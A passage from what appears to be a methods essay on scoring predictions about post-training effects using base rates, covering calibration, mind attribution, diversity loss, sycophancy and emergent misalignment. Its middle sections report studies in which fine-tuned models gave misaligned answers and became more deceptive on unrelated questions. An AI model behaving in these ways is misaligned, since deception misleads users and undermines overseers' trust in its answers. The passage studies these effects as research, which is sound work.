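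| SFT does little harm (2023 study) | 50% | 80% | Wrong | −1.32 |
| More capable base models are no better calibrated | 35% | 70% | Correct | +1.00 |
| Calibration is better where a model can predict its own answers | 60% | 90% | Correct | +0.58 |

The total is about one bit, which doubles the theory's odds. The broad claim contributes less than a tenth of that. The result about capability scores highest because earlier studies of multiple-choice questions had found that larger base models were better calibrated. That score may be too high, because Nakkiran and colleagues did not list the result among their three predictions. The last score may also be too high, because the experiment mixed direct answers with chain-of-thought, and the difference between the two styles could account for much of the pattern.

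Nakkiran and colleagues' theory loses no points for RLHF's small effect on calibration in the 2023 study, because they had said that the theory does not rule out calibrated models after reinforcement learning. For the same reason, it gets very little credit when reinforcement learning does harm calibration.

The SFT prediction may have failed because the theory's conditions weren't met. Nakkiran and colleagues expect calibration only on familiar kinds of data, and only if training stops before the loss on new data starts to rise. Fine-tuning that ran too long or used unusual data would break these conditions, and the 2023 study found more harm from longer fine-tuning and from synthetic data unlike ordinary text. But if such conditions often fail in practice, "SFT does little harm" should have had a lower probability from the start. At 65% instead of 80%, the Mistral success scores 0.38 bits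 and the 2023 failure scores −0.51.

The prediction about chain-of-thought is harder to score. Nakkiran and colleagues predicted that chain-of-thought could break calibration but did not say in which direction, and they acknowledge that the underconfidence they found in base models "may seem surprising". The theory should therefore get no credit for the direction, however unexpected it was.

### Scoring the selective fall in mind attribution

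Developers train models not to claim consciousness, so the low ratings finished models gave their own minds were expected. With a base rate of 85%, correctly predicting this result scores at most 0.23 bits, and also predicting the matching result for chatbots adds almost nothing.

Safety training seemed to lower ratings for animals and natural objects, while ratings for humans and scores on theory-of-mind tests barely changed. There are too few past cases to calculate a base rate for this selective pattern, so the credit for predicting it depends on how likely informed forecasters would have thought it beforehand. Suppose they had given a 60% chance that ratings for animals would fall, and a 50% chance that ratings for humans would barely change if those for animals fell. The probability of both results would be 30%, and a theory that required both could score up to 1.7 bits. However, Kim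 and colleagues had raised the possibility that theory of mind would suffer too, so their starting idea did not require the selective pattern.

A claim that an effect is selective also needs a direct test of the difference, because a significant change for animals and a non-significant one for humans do not show that the two changes differ. Kim and colleagues ran this test in their March study and found that reversing the safety training raised ratings for humans by 1.33 points less than ratings for the other categories (p < 0.001).

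A simpler explanation is a general drift towards answers of about 7. When the July study made the models more inclined to assert their own consciousness, their average ratings of everything, including themselves, technology and the ocean, ended up between 6.8 and 7.6. The rating for humans had started at 7.0, so a general drift would also raise the other ratings and leave that one almost unchanged.

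A control in the July study partly addresses this. Kim and colleagues measured the angle between two directions in Llama 3 8B's activations, one for safe responses and one for attributing minds. Instruction tuning widened it from 100° to 110°, so the two became more opposed. The angle between safety and theory of mind stayed at 86°. When the researchers kept the same animals and objects but asked about physical or functional properties, such as durability, they found no significant change. This suggests the internal shift concerns minds in particular. Asking the models to rate durability on the same 0 to 10 scale would test the drift in ratings more directly.

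The March and July studies used the same three models, and both measured belief in God. Reversing the safety training raised that belief in both studies, by an estimated 2.94 in March and 0.23 in July. The studies may have scored the answers differently. A prediction that belief would rise would have been correct both times, even though no single predicted size could have matched both estimates.

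### Sizes, stages and orderings

A measured size can carry more information than a yes-or-no result, and Pollanen's limit does not apply to it. When Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense compared six base models with their finished versions, calibration error from token probabilities rose in all six, by between 0.05 and 0.36. By Laplace's rule, the base rate for a rise is 7/8, or 88%. Two of the six rises were between 0.12 and 0.25, so the base rate for a rise in that range is 3/8, or 38%. Correctly predicting that range can multiply a theory's odds by up to 2.7, compared with 1.14 for predicting the direction alone. These figures are rough because the six models come from three families.

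A prediction can also score higher by naming the training stage responsible. Karouzos and colleagues cite earlier studies that traced the loss of diversity to three different steps: DPO in storytelling, the reward step in creative tasks, and SFT in reasoning. A forecaster guessing at random among three stages would be right a third of the time, so a correct choice could add up to 1.6 bits to the score. It adds less for the Allen Institute's models now, because SFT is known to have caused the largest average loss in OLMo 2 and both main branches of Olmo 3.

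Rankings are even harder to get right by luck. After SFT, the Think branch of Olmo 3 kept 36% of the base model's variety of meaning on grade-school mathematics, where it got 92% of answers right, and 54% on geometry, where it got 50% right. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that variety falls most on easy tasks with one dominant way to solve them. Suppose someone used this idea to rank four new tasks by how much variety a model would lose on each. A random ranking of the four would have a 1 in 24 chance of being correct.

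A correct prediction of a reversal gets the highest score, because reversals are uncommon in the record. At a base rate of 15%, it can multiply the odds that a theory is right by up to 6.7. For example, Blank and colleagues' account of sycophancy implies that swapping the preferred and rejected responses should reverse DPO's effect, and it did in their experiment.

### Training on harmless data as a control

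An effect can also look like evidence for a theory because researchers did not check whether unrelated training produces it. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested this for emergent misalignment, the spread of bad behaviour from narrow training data to unrelated questions. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on two harmless datasets. One had 5,000 examples of unpopular tastes in subjects such as art, music and architecture. The other had 200 ordinary questions and answers about topics such as manure and medical stool samples.

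They then asked each model eight open-ended questions, 150 times each. A judge model rated 54 of 918 coherent answers (5.88%) as misaligned after training on the first dataset, and 47 of 1,039 (4.52%) after the second. Another study had reported 4.01% after training on malicious code. A theory that malicious training data causes misalignment should therefore get little credit for predicting a rate of 4%, because harmless but unusual data can produce a similar rate. The theory needs to predict how much higher the rate is after malicious training than after harmless training.

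The comparison with malicious code is loose, because the rates depend heavily on the scoring. When Gupta and colleagues rescored the same answers from the first model, the rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%, depending on the judge and whether scores exactly at the cutoff counted. They say their results do not distinguish weakened safety training from lost ability or a changed persona.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, used a different control. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets that induce misalignment. For 12 of these, they also trained a control on the same prompts with good answers, and the controls showed almost no rise in misalignment. This does not contradict the earlier result, because the two kinds of control test different things. Changing only the answers tests whether the bad answers matter, while training on strange but harmless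 data tests whether strangeness is enough, so a theory about malice has to be tested with both.

Domingues and colleagues also measured eight kinds of misbehaviour separately. Deception rose in every model, though only trivially in one, and it rose the most for nine of the 13 datasets. A prediction that always named deception as the main effect would therefore be right about 70% of the time. Among 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical overall rates on the usual eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour, measured as a share of how much worse each model could have become. A theory that predicted which behaviours a dataset would worsen would score higher than one that predicted only the overall rate. Each combination of model and dataset was trained only once, so some of these differences may not recur.

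### Registering a minimum effect

Registering a prediction before the experiment stops researchers from choosing a favourable metric afterwards, but the predicted result can still be one that was likely anyway. *I've Seen How This Goes* registered three predicted directions but no minimum effect size, so any statistically detectable fall would have counted as a success.

*Free Energy Heuristics* (Bogdan, 2026) set a harder test, although it concerns prompting rather than training. It tested the theory that longer reasoning makes a model's answers worse when the model cannot tell how reliable its evidence is, as with one-off forecasts or open-ended dilemmas. The registered rule required at least a 95% probability that longer reasoning was more harmful on such questions than on controls, and a fall in accuracy of more than 6 percentage points. An equally certain effect in the opposite direction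 would have counted as refuting the theory.

Across seven models and 7,875 responses, accuracy on the uncertain questions fell by 17.3 points (95% interval 7.7 to 25.5), and even the low end of that interval exceeds the minimum. Control questions with definite answers showed no such drop. The effect was weaker in the two most advanced models and absent or reversed in the two weakest. Bogdan argues that the theory predicts this variation, but the registered rule did not test it, so that prediction deserves less credit than the main result.

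Adding a minimum size to a prediction lowers its base rate, because small shifts no longer count as successes. Of the six models with known rises in calibration error, three had rises of more than 0.12. Registering "a rise of more than 0.12" instead of "a rise" would lower the base rate from 88% to 50% and raise the most a success could multiply the odds by from 1.14 to 2. The registration should also include the base rate, since a researcher who chooses it afterwards can make almost any success look impressive.

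### Is the choice of reference class arbitrary?

Every base rate depends on which past cases count as comparable, and reasonable people can disagree about that. A critic could therefore argue that the score reflects the scorer's choice of cases more than the theory's merit.

The choice of reference class often makes little difference to the conclusion. For the claim that post-training harms calibration, a reader might take the base rate from all post-training (75–95%) or from RLHF and DPO alone (65–90%). Even at 65%, the figure most favourable to the theory, a correct prediction multiplies the theory's odds by at most 1.54.

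In other cases the choice matters a great deal, and the disagreement may be about an unknown fact. If a company has trained a new model to be calibrated, the chance that its calibration gets worse is perhaps 12%, compared with 85% for ordinary post-training. A forecaster who thinks there is a 20% chance that the company did this can combine the two figures to get about 70% (0.8 × 85% + 0.2 × 12%).

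The reference class can use any distinction that an informed person who doesn't hold the theory would consider relevant, such as model size or the use of a length penalty. It should leave out distinctions that come only from the theory. For example, Blank and colleagues predict sycophancy based on which models wrote the preference pairs. A base rate calculated only from cases with the same kind of pairs would already contain their prediction, so a correct prediction would earn the theory no credit.

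Even if every model is unique and no class fits exactly, it is better to start from a broad class and adjust as closer cases arrive, as in the formula with m above, than to refuse to choose one. Someone who refuses to choose a class and counts each success as a surprise is in effect assuming a base rate of 50% or less.

Sometimes two reasonable reference classes give very different base rates, such as 20% and 80%. A successful prediction is worth up to 2.3 bits at the 20% rate but only up to 0.3 bits at the 80% rate. Researchers should report both figures. Testing more models would do more to resolve the difference than further argument about which class to use.
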